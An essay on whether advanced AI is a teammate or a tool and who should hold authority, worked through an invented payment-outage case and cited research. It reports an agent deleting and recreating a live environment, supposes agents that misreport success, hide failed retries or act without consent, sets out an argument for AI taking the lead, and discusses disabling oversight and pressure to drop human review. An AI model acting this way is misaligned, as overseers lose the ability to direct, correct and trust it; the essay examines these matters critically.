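# Is advanced AI a teammate or a tool, and who should have authority over whom?

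## The question and its terms

People increasingly work alongside artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. When a person and a system disagree about what to do next, someone must decide who has the final say, a question that concerns managers and lawyers as much as philosophers. Some people argue that advanced AI is a member of the team and will soon be the ablest member, so people should defer to it, acting on its judgement instead of their own, as a novice on a sports team defers to a star player. Some opponents of this argument regard AI as an instrument that its owner may use as the owner sees fit. Others are willing to call it a teammate but deny that the ablest teammate has any special claim to be in charge.

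### A disagreement over a repair

In an invented case, an online shop's payment service fails at two in the morning. The junior engineer on call works with an AI agent that the shop rents from its developer. After going through the logs, the agent recommends deleting the environment the service runs in and rebuilding it from a clean copy. The engineer wants to undo the previous day's software update and see whether that helps. They cannot do both. In earlier disagreements like this, the agent was right nine times in ten. The shop loses sales while they argue, so someone has to decide.

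An agent here means a system that pursues goals over many steps and chooses its own actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect the systems around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists more agentic capabilities, including making and executing plans, delegating tasks and reaching goals despite obstacles. If a chatbot recommended the rebuild, the engineer would still have to type the commands, but an agent with the right passwords could start the rebuild itself.

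Five things that people tend to run together come apart in this case.

Capability is how well a party performs a given kind of task, so "more capable" always means more capable at a particular task. The agent is better than the engineer at diagnosing faults in the payment service, but it may be worse at a related task, such as guessing which customers will complain in the morning.

Authority is the right to decide and to have others follow the decision. If the shop's rules give it to whoever is on call, the on-call engineer has it, even on nights when the agent turns out to have been correct. The rule may be foolish, and the shop can change it, but the agent's record does not change it.

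Control is the actual power to determine what happens, with or without a right to it. At two in the morning, account permissions determine who has control. If the agent's account lets it delete the environment without being asked, the agent has control that nobody authorised it to use. If only the engineer's account allows deletion, she can block the rebuild even when the rules tell her to go ahead.

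Leadership is directing a shared activity, with or without final authority. If the agent has spent the past hour telling the engineer which logs to open and which tests to run, it has led the repair, even though the final decision is hers.

Ownership is a bundle of legal rights over a thing, including the rights to use, manage, sell and destroy it. The engineer owns nothing in this story. The shop owns its data, and the developer owns the agent, which the shop has paid for permission to use.

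Sociologists of work make a similar distinction. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an AI system that recommends how to divide work among staff. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the recommendations become default assignments, and an employee who wants to depart from one has to justify doing so. The software can be identical in both workplaces, but its output has far more authority in the second. They also distinguish authority from trust (what people expect of a system's competence and reliability), reliance (whether they use its output) and legitimacy (whether they regard the arrangement as proper). For example, an employee may have to follow a system she distrusts, or may trust its advice completely but deny that it has any right to tell her what to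 do.

Amazon has had some real incidents of this general kind, though the facts are in dispute. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a Financial Times report about Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to the report, engineers there let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours. Amazon rejected this account, saying that the interruption affected a single service in one of its 39 regions and that the cause was a misconfigured role (wrong settings for who may do what), which could have happened with any developer tool. On Amazon's version, the failure was one of control, because somebody's permissions were wrong. The remedies Amazon listed included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.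 That remedy makes sense on either version, and it changes who has to agree before anyone touches the live system without changing the agent's capability.

In a later outage, on Amazon's shopping site, an AI tool gave advice but took no action. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's own systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The engineer made the decision, but the tool's advice still influenced the outcome. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a report that Amazon would start requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied having any such requirement. A company that did adopt such a rule would be assigning authority by seniority, regardless of how accurate the tool was.

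### The argument in four steps

This is the argument for letting the agent make the final decision about the payment repair, and for letting AI make final decisions more generally.

1. Advanced AI is a teammate.
2. It is, or will be, far more capable than the people it works with.
3. The most capable member of a team should lead it.
4. So AI should lead.

If the words keep the same meaning from line to line, the conclusion follows. The work is all in the premises.

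Premise 1 contrasts a teammate with a tool. A tool, or instrument, is something that people use for their own ends and that has no standing to decide what to do. A teammate shares a goal with others, coordinates with them and does its part reliably enough for them to count on it. Premise 1 is true of the agent in the shop only if the agent meets all of these conditions, and meets them in a sense strong enough for a rule about team members to apply to it. Many people already talk as if AI does. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, cite a 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG in which 76% of the executives regarded agentic AI as closer to a coworker than to a tool. This is evidence of how executives think of AI, but it doesn't settle what AI is. Ferrazzi and Smith found people approaching agents in five ways, as a tool, an intern, a service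 provider, a teammate or an expert, and they add that the same system may fit different descriptions on different tasks. Premise 1 could therefore be true of an agent when it helps to plan a product launch and false when it reformats a report. Yasseri and colleagues place AI somewhere between tool and social partner, because people often expect it to treat them fairly but feel less obliged to treat it fairly in return.

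The phrase "is, or will be" in premise 2 combines a claim about the present with a forecast, and using the argument to decide what the engineer should do tonight requires the claim about the present. The AI company Anthropic takes the forecast seriously. Its *Claude’s Constitution*, a January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, speaks of creating non-human entities whose capabilities may come to rival or exceed those of people. It is harder to settle which capability the premise is about. The agent's nine-in-ten record is for diagnosing faults. Premise 3 gives the lead to the most capable member, so the argument needs the agent to be better at whatever leading requires, and a record of good diagnoses is only part of the evidence for that.

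Premise 3 is a claim about teams in general. Its "should" can mean that a team will get better results under its ablest member, which observation could confirm or refute. It can also mean that the other members have a duty to obey the ablest one, a claim on which theories of authority in moral and political philosophy disagree. Even the claim about results holds only if the other members can tell who is ablest and the ablest member shares the team's aims. A highly skilled leader pursuing some other aim would leave the team worse off than an honest but incompetent one.

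### Two ways to resist it

One way to resist the argument is to deny premise 1. On this view, AI is a tool, a tool is not a member of anything, and its owner decides what to do with it. Amazon's response to the Kiro report partly reflects this view, since the company treated the agent like any other developer tool and attributed the error to its users. Ferrazzi and Smith describe the corresponding working relationship, in which a person operates the system, evaluates the output and remains responsible for the result. They think this relationship suits narrow, repeatable tasks but becomes insufficient as agents gain autonomy.

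Calling the agent a tool gives the decision to an owner, which may do little to help the engineer. Her managers could order staff to carry out whatever repair the agent recommends, as in the workplace where recommendations become default assignments. The agent would still be a tool, but the engineer would have to follow it because her employer said so. It is also not obvious which owner should decide when one company owns the agent and another owns the data that the agent proposes to delete.

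The other way is to grant premise 1 and deny premise 3. The agent may be a full member of the team, but authority and control still do not follow capability. Ferrazzi and Smith argue for this position in business. They hold that an agent can work as a teammate while a person remains accountable for the outcome, and that calling the agent a teammate leaves open how much authority to grant it. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, concedes more to the AI. In what he calls a co-equal arrangement, a person and an AI system can each redirect the work, for instance by changing how they frame the problem or what they count as evidence. His example is a researcher and a reasoning system that spend weeks developing lines of inquiry together, each adjusting to the other. But he states that co-equal work does not imply equal legal authority or equal final accountability,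 and that formal responsibility will stay with people in most organisations.

Anthropic combines the two halves of this position in a single document. It hopes that Claude and its successors will help with humanity's problems "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant". It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate overseers' ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, although Claude may object openly and decline to take part in what it finds morally abhorrent. In an example similar to the payment repair, a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then attempt the fix the user's way.

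Anthropic has different reasons for the two requests. The user gets his way over the bug because people have a right to make decisions within their own purview, and that would remain true however capable Claude became. (In the shop, the purview is the employer's, and the engineer decides only because the employer put her on call.) The reason for oversight is that people cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and capabilities are good enough for them to trust its judgement, and Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. Someone who relies on the second reason alone is postponing premise 3 more than rejecting it, because once verification became possible, a capable AI with good values might have a strong claim to lead.

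The two ways of resisting the argument are independent, because premise 1 concerns what AI is and premise 3 concerns how a team should distribute authority. Someone who accepts both, along with premise 2, has to accept that AI should lead. Someone who rejects premise 1 but accepts premise 3 thinks that the ablest person should run the team and that AI is not a candidate. Someone who accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 3 can consistently keep people in charge of something they sincerely call a teammate. One can also reject both. Much of the dispute over whether AI "is really" a colleague therefore matters less than the participants suppose. Even if the argument fails, AI might still deserve the lead in some setting for a reason unrelated to teams, such as that no person could react in time.

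### Three meanings of "lead"

So far, the word "lead" has covered at least three different things, and the argument may succeed for one of them and fail for another.

A party can lead by making the decisive moves, that is, by doing the part of the work the result depends on. In the shop, that means finding the fault and repairing it. Premise 3 is most plausible for this kind of leading. If the agent finds faults better than anyone else on shift, it should look for them. The engineer gives up no authority by letting it do so, just as a ward sister gives up none by letting a surgeon operate.

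A party can also lead by directing the others. For example, the agent might send the engineer to check the backups, test the rebuild in the meantime, and then decide what comes next. Skill at repair helps with this, but coordination is a separate skill that involves knowing what each colleague can do and noticing when one of them is lost. Whether AI systems have that skill is an empirical question. An agent could have it without having any say over the group's goals, just as an ambulance dispatcher directs crews but does not set the aims of the health service.

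The last word on goals covers what the team is trying to achieve, which losses it will accept and when it should stop. Suppose the rebuild would restore payments in ten minutes but wipe out the last hour of orders, while undoing the update would take until morning and lose none. Even if the agent predicts both outcomes perfectly, someone must still decide whether restoring payments sooner is worth losing an hour of orders, and a record of correct diagnoses is poor evidence that the agent would decide this well. A defender of the argument can reply that a sufficiently advanced AI would also weigh such trade-offs better, and might understand the shop's interests better than its managers do. That may be true, but premise 2 would then have to cover judgement about ends as well as means, which is a much larger claim, and premise 3 would have to mean that better judgement gives the AI a right to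 decide on other people's behalf.

These meanings are harder to separate in practice. Jadad divides leadership into framing the problem, generating options, challenging them, redirecting the work or deciding, and answering for the result. Framing is difficult to separate from deciding because it can shape a decision that someone else makes. If the agent reports two possible repairs and mentions only how long each would take, the engineer makes the final decision, but the agent has already narrowed the question. Jadad warns that a named person may keep approving decisions after the real influence over them has moved elsewhere, making oversight ceremonial.

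The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a related distinction for society at large. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines the measures that restrain it, for example by disabling oversight. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens even though the AI doesn't resist it. An AI could come to settle goals in this passive way merely by making the decisive moves for long enough, even if no one had accepted premise 3. An engineer who has approved two hundred of the agent's plans in a row without reading them still has authority over the agent but very little control.

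## What makes something a teammate rather than a tool

Whether advanced AI is a teammate, as premise 1 holds, depends on what a teammate must be able to do. Engineers and psychologists who study how people work with machines have tried to define "teammate" precisely enough to guide design, partly because automation used to be hard to work with. Pilots of highly automated airliners, for instance, sometimes could not tell what the automation was doing, why, or what it would do next.

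### What joint work requires

That example comes from *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004), which discusses people before turning to machines. The paper argues that people who do something together need four things: an agreement to work together, which is usually unspoken; the ability to predict one another; the ability to direct one another; and common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and can take for granted when they talk.

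The agreement is called the Basic Compact. Each party commits to aligning their goals to some extent, which usually means that someone sets aside a short-term goal. The parties may want the same thing, like runners in a relay team, or compatible things, like drivers who each want to get home safely. Anyone who intends to drop out must tell the others. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the usual expectations no longer hold.

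The agent in the online shop meets these requirements fairly well. It can take on the goal of restoring payments, adjust its plan when the engineer objects and write her a message when it gets stuck. In 2004 Klein and colleagues judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compacts people make with each other. Today's agents come closer simply because they can discuss the work in ordinary language. They are probably weakest on the duty to announce a withdrawal. An agent that fails to find the fault, quietly starts on an easier problem and reports success has left the joint activity without telling the engineer.

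Predictability is harder to achieve, and greater capability may not help. Klein and colleagues point out that the more a system adapts to its circumstances, the less predictable it becomes to the people around it. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni complains that a language model can give a phenomenally good answer and then a terrible one when the user slightly rewords the question. Better models may fix that, but an agent that finds a repair the engineer would never have thought of is hard for her to predict because it is better than she is. Human experts surprise their colleagues too, and skilled teams get used to each other through long practice. Organisations with high staff turnover can't rely on practice, so they use written procedures instead. A shop is more like these organisations if the AI's developer keeps replacing the agent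 with a new version, and its engineers will need rules about what the agent may do without asking.

Directability means that one team member can deliberately change what another is doing as conditions and priorities change. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, pair it with observability, so that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and redirect it when needed. Users can redirect current agents in plain language, and administrators can also limit what an agent's account may do. These limits have to be set correctly, and by Amazon's account they were not in the Kiro incident.

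Klein and colleagues illustrate common ground with an army exercise. A critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed, so he telephoned to ask. People check on each other like this all day without thinking about it, but machines often fail to. An autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, who learn of the trouble only when the automation nears its limits and they have to take over in a hurry. An AI agent that retries a failing step forty times and reports only the attempt that worked similarly leaves its users unaware of a problem. The agent's ability to use language is of limited help because, as Etzioni warns, the explanation an AI system gives may not reflect the process that produced its answer. An engineer who trusts such an explanation would believe that she and the agent share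 an understanding of the fault when they do not.

By these criteria, a current AI agent can be a passable teammate, strongest on directability and weakest on common ground. Much depends on the set-up, since the same model could meet the criteria at a company where engineers can see its plans and interrupt it, but fail them at one where it runs overnight and engineers read the summary in the morning.

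### Whether an agent can share a goal

A critic may object that all this describes good behaviour but not whether the agent really shares the goal, which is what matters. Michael Bratman gives the standard philosophical account of sharing a goal. When two people paint a house together, each intends that *they* paint it. Each also intends that this come about through both people's intentions and through detailed plans that fit together, so one can't be set on red while the other is set on blue. All of this is common knowledge between them. Their reasons can differ, with one wanting a nicer house and the other wanting the wages.

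On Bratman's account, two people don't share an intention if one of them plans to achieve it by bypassing the other's agency. Someone who intends that "we" travel to New York, and plans to get there by locking the other person in the boot of a car, does not share an intention with the passenger, even if the passenger had wanted to go all along. Similarly, an AI agent that deletes the environment while the engineer is looking at something else, knowing she would object, is not acting with her, even though they have the same goal.

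Bratman defines an intention by its role in planning. It settles a question, guides the search for means and rules out conflicting options. An agent that keeps a plan, and revises it to fit the engineer's, has something close to an intention in that sense. James McCarthy, a researcher on training, asked fellow specialists in an online discussion whether machines can be teammates, and his *Tools or Teammates?* (2023) reports that some researchers say they can't, because machines lack robust mental models and have limited self-awareness. That objection is strongest if "teammate" is a term of respect owed only to someone who can care how things turn out, and weaker if the word is used to predict whether the joint work will go well. By 2004, software designers had already built formal models of shared intention into groups of programs. Klein and colleagues describe these models helping the programs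 recover when a plan failed, without anyone having to settle what the programs felt.

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, ask whether members of a human-AI team have to share the goal of the immediate task or the goal of the team as a whole, and they criticize the usual definitions for leaving this open. The engineer and the agent clearly share the goal of getting payments working, but it is much less clear that they share the shop's wider aims, such as keeping the customers whose orders would be lost in a rebuild.

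Hughes and Habli's search of the research literature suggests that people use the word "team" loosely. They read 252 papers on human-AI teams and discarded 111 because these used the phrase only for the performance of some combination of people and AI, without further describing the set-up. After further screening, they kept 53 papers with experiments and sorted the teams in them into five types. In one experiment, a person and an AI used face recognition to decide who could enter a building. In another, two people and an AI flew a mission to take reconnaissance photographs. Both counted as human-AI teams, but findings about one might not apply to the other.

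A loose definition of "teammate" covers too much. In McCarthy's discussion, the psychologist Nancy Cooke defined a teammate in the usual way, as a member of a mixed, interdependent team whose members have different roles and work toward a common goal. Christopher Miller, who works on human-machine interaction, agreed that machines can be teammates but observed that a lever might also qualify, because it is independent of him, has its own role and helps him move a stone.

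Requiring teammates to be interdependent largely rules out the lever. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) based their Coactive Design approach on interdependence. The designer works out how the parties will depend on each other and uses that to guide how autonomous to make the machine. The psychological classification that Hughes and Habli use recognises several degrees of interdependence. Members may contribute separately to a result, wait for one another's output, go back and forth in pairs or all work together as a unit. The person pushes the lever and the stone moves, but there is no exchange between person and lever. The engineer and the agent do go back and forth, since what she finds in the backups changes what it should try, and its tests change what she should look for. When the same agent reformats a report, she hands over a file and gets one back, so "tool" describes it adequately.

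Kartik Talamadupula, who heads AI at a company selling an AI operating system for mixed workforces, told Communications of the ACM that a robotic agent needs more autonomy before it can be a true member of a team. Autonomy may be necessary for some roles, but it is hardly sufficient. An agent that can do everything alone has less need to coordinate with others and may therefore be a worse teammate.

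### The case for calling it a tool

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued for decades that software should give its users more control. He objects to the teammate metaphor mainly because he thinks it leads designers to build something that behaves like a person and neglect what computers do better than people. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*, he describes a rescue robot whose designers had it send its operators text messages about what its camera saw, even though the operators could have looked at the video. He wants designers to build "supertools", his word for devices such as the Da Vinci surgical system and the Bloomberg terminal, which make an expert far more effective and leave the expert in charge.

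Shneiderman's other objection is that computers are never liable or accountable in any legal system, which he expects to continue. Neil Armstrong used plenty of automation to land the Lunar Module, but he was in charge and the module was not his partner. Shneiderman also cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who worries that people will expect human-like robots to take responsibility they cannot bear.

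The psychologist Clifford Nass became known for showing that people respond socially to computers designed to be like humans. Shneiderman calls the inference that designers should therefore build them that way "Nass's fallacy". But Nass later concluded, in work with Victoria Groom that Shneiderman quotes in support of his own view, that "robots fail as teammates". Groom and Nass reasoned that the word "teammate" leads people to expect a machine to fill a human role, and that they react badly when it can't.

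The argument about design has held up only in part. In 2021 Shneiderman expected human-like designs to keep succeeding only as entertainment, crash-test dummies and medical mannequins. ChatGPT came out the following year, and people now use conversational systems as tutors, assistants and work teammates, among other roles. Talking has proved a good way to operate a computer for much office work. His point about the rescue robot is still sound, though. An engineer with a failing payment service may learn more from a graph of the errors than from an agent's paragraph about them.

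Someone can be on a team without being able to answer for the outcome, so the responsibility objection is true but doesn't rule out AI being a teammate. A twelve-year-old who helps sail her father's boat is part of the crew even though she wouldn't be liable for a collision. Someone else has to be responsible for what such a member does, which is a reason to be careful about its rank. Shneiderman also says that users should feel fine about describing their computers as teammates in everyday speech.

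Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects to calling AI a "collaborator". To collaborate is to labour together, so he asks whose labour the AI's share is. With ordinary software, it is fairly clear what the toolmaker and the user each contribute. Almost every AI system, he argues, also involves data labellers, who provide examples of how to do the job. He cites a report that Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour producing the data behind ChatGPT's filters for toxic content. Calling the system a collaborator credits it with skill taken from the labellers. He would have people call AI a tool, on the grounds that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration".

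Sarkar grants that people adopted the metaphor with good intentions, to picture a future in which AI helps workers instead of replacing them. His complaint about credit and pay seems right whatever we call the system, but calling it a tool may not fix the problem, since people who buy hammers rarely think about who made them. Where an agent got its skill also tells us little about whether the engineer can now predict, direct and rely on it. Sarkar addresses the agent's behavior directly in one place, where he asks whether AI behaves in all important respects as a human collaborator does and answers that, for now, it almost certainly does not. Few would disagree, but a search dog doesn't meet that standard either.

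### Dogs, sidekicks and supervised partners

Working dogs show that a teammate need not be a person. Navy Times' *Learning how to work with your robot colleagues* (2018) compares future teams of soldiers and robots with the teams that people and dogs form for hunting and bomb detection. McCarthy reports that researchers often use search-and-rescue dogs to show that a teammate need not think like a human, and Cooke and her co-authors suggest regarding machine teammates as members of another species. A search dog shares a task with its handler, responds to direction, signals what it has found and has a far better sense of smell than the handler, but people don't put it in command.

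The comparison with dogs is imperfect. People bred dogs over thousands of years to get on with people, and no dog has a manufacturer who can change its temperament overnight. In *The New Breed*, Kate Darling proposes the history of human dealings with animals as a guide to living with robots. Simon Ings, reviewing the book, adds that people design robots and could use them to exploit our better nature. A more basic limit is that the dog is better than the handler at smelling but worse at nearly everything else, including deciding where to search. The argument for AI leadership concerns a teammate that is better at deciding too, so we can't learn much about it from dogs.

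*Machines as Teammates* (2020), by Isabella Seeber and colleagues, sets out a research agenda on what machines, and the groups and institutions around them, would have to be like for such teams to work well. That seems the sensible way to use the metaphor. The title is therefore a research question more than a finding that machines are already teammates.

Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, find the dispute "quite sterile" for people who build things. They propose AI that acts as a sidekick that does some of the work, makes the rest easier, anticipates what the user needs and stays out of the way. The user remains in control and can switch the help on or off. One of their prototypes is for the US Navy, which is short of experienced aircraft mechanics. It uses augmented-reality glasses to show junior mechanics step-by-step instructions and tips so that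 they can perform like experts. Two of the three authors work for Aptima, which holds a trademark on the word "Sidekick". The paper describes prototypes but does not test them against systems designed as tools or as teammates.

Still, the system in the mechanic's glasses knows more about the job than the mechanic does and tells the mechanic what to do next, so in one sense it leads, although the mechanic can take the glasses off. Bruni and colleagues' examples from fiction also show, perhaps better than they intended, that sidekicks are subordinate because of their part in the story, whatever their talents. One of the examples is Hermione Granger, who is better than Harry Potter at most kinds of magic.

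The philosopher Sven Nyholm reaches a similar arrangement by considering who is responsible when a self-driving car hurts someone. He argues that the car acts in a limited sense, but as part of a collaboration in which people choose the destination, supervise, and can intervene or change how the car behaves. Responsibility therefore stays with the people, and the car should not be seen as a lone agent that nobody answers for. On this view, collaboration is compatible with human authority, and Shneiderman and the defenders of the teammate metaphor disagree only about vocabulary. The view depends on people actually supervising, so it would misdescribe an engineer who approves every plan without reading it.

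### Which rules of teamwork carry over

The word "teammate" doesn't specify much about how an AI should behave. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that proper conduct depends on the particular relationship. In one example, a chatbot declines to discuss a user's loneliness and recommends looking for help elsewhere. The same response would be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor but an alarming failure for a mental-health screener. The paper sorts the cooperative functions of relationships into hierarchy, care, transaction and mating, and asks how far the rules attached to each should apply to an AI that may have no conscious experience and does not get tired. All of these except mating are relevant to a payment repair.

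The norms of exchange between colleagues don't transfer well to AI agents. Colleagues return favours and expect a fair share of the credit and the dull jobs, but an agent that doesn't tire has no use for a lighter shift next week. The real exchange is between the shop, which pays for the agent, and the developer, which supplies it. Earp and colleagues describe human-AI relationships as layered because the system's provider shapes how it treats the user. If an agent recommends an expensive repair, the engineer might wonder whether another company benefits, which she normally wouldn't with a human colleague.

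Care between teammates carries over to work with AI in only one direction, from the agent to the human. If present systems lack subjective experience, the engineer owes the agent no rest or sympathy, though this would change if such systems turned out to have interests that matter morally for their own sake. The engineer may still need some care at four in the morning, and an agent that keeps sending her new tests without noticing how slowly she is answering is a poor colleague.

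The norms of hierarchy carry over most easily when the AI is the subordinate. Earp and colleagues note that these norms are meant to be lopsided, since a boss may give an employee orders that the employee may not give the boss. A good follower has to understand what the person in charge wants, including what they leave unsaid, and carry it out. It also has to speak up when it can't do so or when the order looks like a mistake. Agents can already do a good deal of this. A good leader has to do more. Hughes and Habli list choosing a direction and aligning the members' goals among the functions of leadership, and an AI might become good at both. But people also expect leaders to answer for results and to know what they are asking of those they lead. A manager who keeps the staff up all night is usually exhausted too, which acts as a check. An agent that doesn't get tired would have to learn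 its staff's limits by observation, and it wouldn't lose its job if it misjudged them.

### What the label does to people

People may treat a computer as a teammate if they believe that they and the computer depend on each other. *Can computers be teammates?* (1996) tested this in a laboratory experiment with 56 people, varying whether the person and the computer had a shared team identity and whether the person believed that the two were interdependent. Shared identity, which amounts to a label, made no difference by itself. Participants who believed they were interdependent with the computer came to regard it as part of their team, thought its information was of higher quality and went along with it more. The sample was small and the computers were those of the mid-1990s, but the result fits Johnson and colleagues' later argument about design, that interdependence is what makes work joint.

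Another experiment, with 54 teams that each worked with a robot, found a larger role for identity. The researchers encouraged some teams to identify with their robot and others not to, and separately did the same for identifying with the team. Identifying with the robot raised trust in the robot, and identifying with the team raised trust in teammates. Teams that trusted their robot more also performed better, while greater trust in teammates was associated with greater satisfaction. Because the researchers manipulated identification but only measured trust, the evidence that trust improves performance is weaker than the evidence that identification raises trust. Some robots may have behaved better than others, which could have raised both trust and performance.

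Small human touches can have similar effects. Stephanie Tulk Jesso, an engineering professor who took part in McCarthy's discussion, cites an experiment in which giving a self-driving car a human name and voice made people trust it more and think it more competent, although the name does not improve the driving. If the word "teammate" works the same way, it could make the engineer more willing to accept the agent's repair without giving her a better reason to. That should trouble advocates of deference, whose argument depends on people recognising real ability.

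The evidence on blame is more mixed. Tulk Jesso also cites a finding that people punish a human partner for unfairness but do not regard the same action by a computer as unfair. Miller, however, observes that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer but is more likely to blame the machine when a computer or robot does something that harms the team. This difference may depend more on how complex the machines are than on what they are called. Either way, an engineer who blames her AI "teammate" for a lost hour of orders is blaming the only party to the repair that cannot be held accountable.

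The word "tool" is misleading too. Michael Rayo, who studies joint human-machine work at Ohio State University, warns in the same discussion that the word hides how much a system that draws conclusions from data affects its user's thinking, for instance by framing the problem. Another participant, Stephen Gilbert, would drop both labels and ask whether people accurately understand what a particular agent can do for them and to them. They would have to revise that understanding after each update. He adds that under time pressure we sometimes treat human teammates like tools.

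### Membership and rank

Even if the agent passes every test, and the engineer can predict it, direct it and share a plan with it, its place in the chain of command is still undecided. In the classification that Hughes and Habli use, who leads a team is separate from who belongs to it. One member may lead throughout, several may lead at once, members may take turns, or a manager outside the team may lead. The classification also includes expert advice as a kind of work, and defines the adviser as someone without authority over the person advised.

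Teams have always had junior members. Klein and colleagues thought agents might one day join human teams in the way that "a young child or a novice can". They had in mind brittle, literal-minded software, which no longer describes the best systems. But they saw no contradiction in a teammate having low rank, and greater capability doesn't create one. Cooke and her co-authors state explicitly that considering a machine a teammate does not mean that the machine is in control.

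Klein and colleagues want team members to be able to negotiate goals when the situation changes. So if an agent discovers that a rebuild would erase an hour of orders, it should say so, and the engineer should hear it out before she decides. Unlike ignoring a tool, ignoring a teammate is often a failure of teamwork. Being a teammate therefore entitles the agent to be heard, but not to make the final decision.

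The same criteria also apply to whoever leads. Klein and colleagues require members to be *mutually* directable, so a captain must also respond when the others see something going wrong. An AI that took the lead and then stopped accepting direction from the people around it might run the repair superbly, but it would no longer be their teammate. The first premise of the argument for putting it in charge would then be false.

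## Whether capable AI can be kept an instrument

When people call AI a tool, some mean that it already is one and others mean that we should keep it one. Researchers and their critics have argued since at least 2012 about whether anyone could keep a very capable system a tool. Most of them use "tool" in a narrow sense, for a system that works out what to do and shows the answer to a person, who decides whether to act on it. A dishwasher is a tool in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't control how people run the kitchen, but it isn't one in the narrow sense, because it washes the dishes itself.

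### Showing a plan and carrying it out

The narrow sense comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing a charity that hoped to make superintelligent AI safe by giving it the right goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the best-qualified people alive had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this. He thought the charity had overlooked a safer option, which was to build AI that works like Google Maps. Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, but it only displays the best route it has found, and he can change the settings or ignore it.

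Karnofsky imagined two programs, an agent and a tool, that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. The tool isn't instructed to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect its reports to be deceptive. Since nearly all software keeps calculating separate from acting, or could, he thought we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

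Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), answering for the charity in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued mainly that "show the user a plan" is simple in English but not in code. A program can't examine every possible plan, so it needs a clever way to search, which for a hard enough problem might have to include original research. It must also work out what the user wants and explain its answer to someone who may be unable to check it. If you ask a chess computer why it told you to move a pawn, the true explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If the programmers then require plans that people can understand, the program has to choose among explanations by their effect on a human mind.

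Yudkowsky borrowed an example of how that could go wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction proves accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost.

A program benefits from manipulating its user only if it gets credit for what the user does after reading its answer. A route planner that scores each route by how long the drive would take gains nothing by frightening the driver. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the general point that a system can rank options by their results without being rewarded for getting the client to pick one. He adds that competition may still favour systems whose messages people find appealing, which has proved the more practical worry. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their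 answers, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, notes that raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong. A chatbot trained this way can mislead the people who act on its answers, even if it never takes an action itself.

Yudkowsky also argued that software usually acts without waiting for permission. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. We notice the programs that do consult us because their requests draw our attention. In most other cases, he said, getting human advice takes more effort than the advice is worth.

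### One repair, done both ways

Limiting an AI to the role of a tool slows work more when the system has to stop more often for a person. Suppose the shop's payment fault comes from a few bad lines of code. The tool version of the AI reads the logs and prints three possible corrections, with the lines to change, the chance that each will work and what else it might break. The engineer picks one, edits the file and runs the tests. If the tests fail, she pastes the error message back in and gets three more suggestions. The agent version edits the file itself, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass, then deploys the new code.

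If the repair takes twenty attempts, and the engineer needs three minutes to apply and test each one, the tool version takes her an hour of dull work. One compromise is to let the agent experiment freely on a copy and ask her only before anything goes live. Suppose the agent's work now takes 48 minutes and her review takes 12. If next year's model is ten times faster, the agent's work drops to 4.8 minutes and the whole repair to 16.8, most of which is her review. However fast later models get, the repair can't take less than the 12 minutes she spends on review, so the total speed-up can't exceed five times. This limit is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

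Gwern uses the law to explain why companies will want to remove people from the process. Skipping the review would have cut the shop's repair time by 20% with the old model, but would cut it by 71% with the new one, so the engineer now looks like the problem even though she is as careful as before. In high-frequency trading, a firm whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay can at most double its speed by speeding up everything else, which is a severe disadvantage. In chess, people also became a hindrance, but through error rather than delay. In early contests between human-computer pairs, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, people were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

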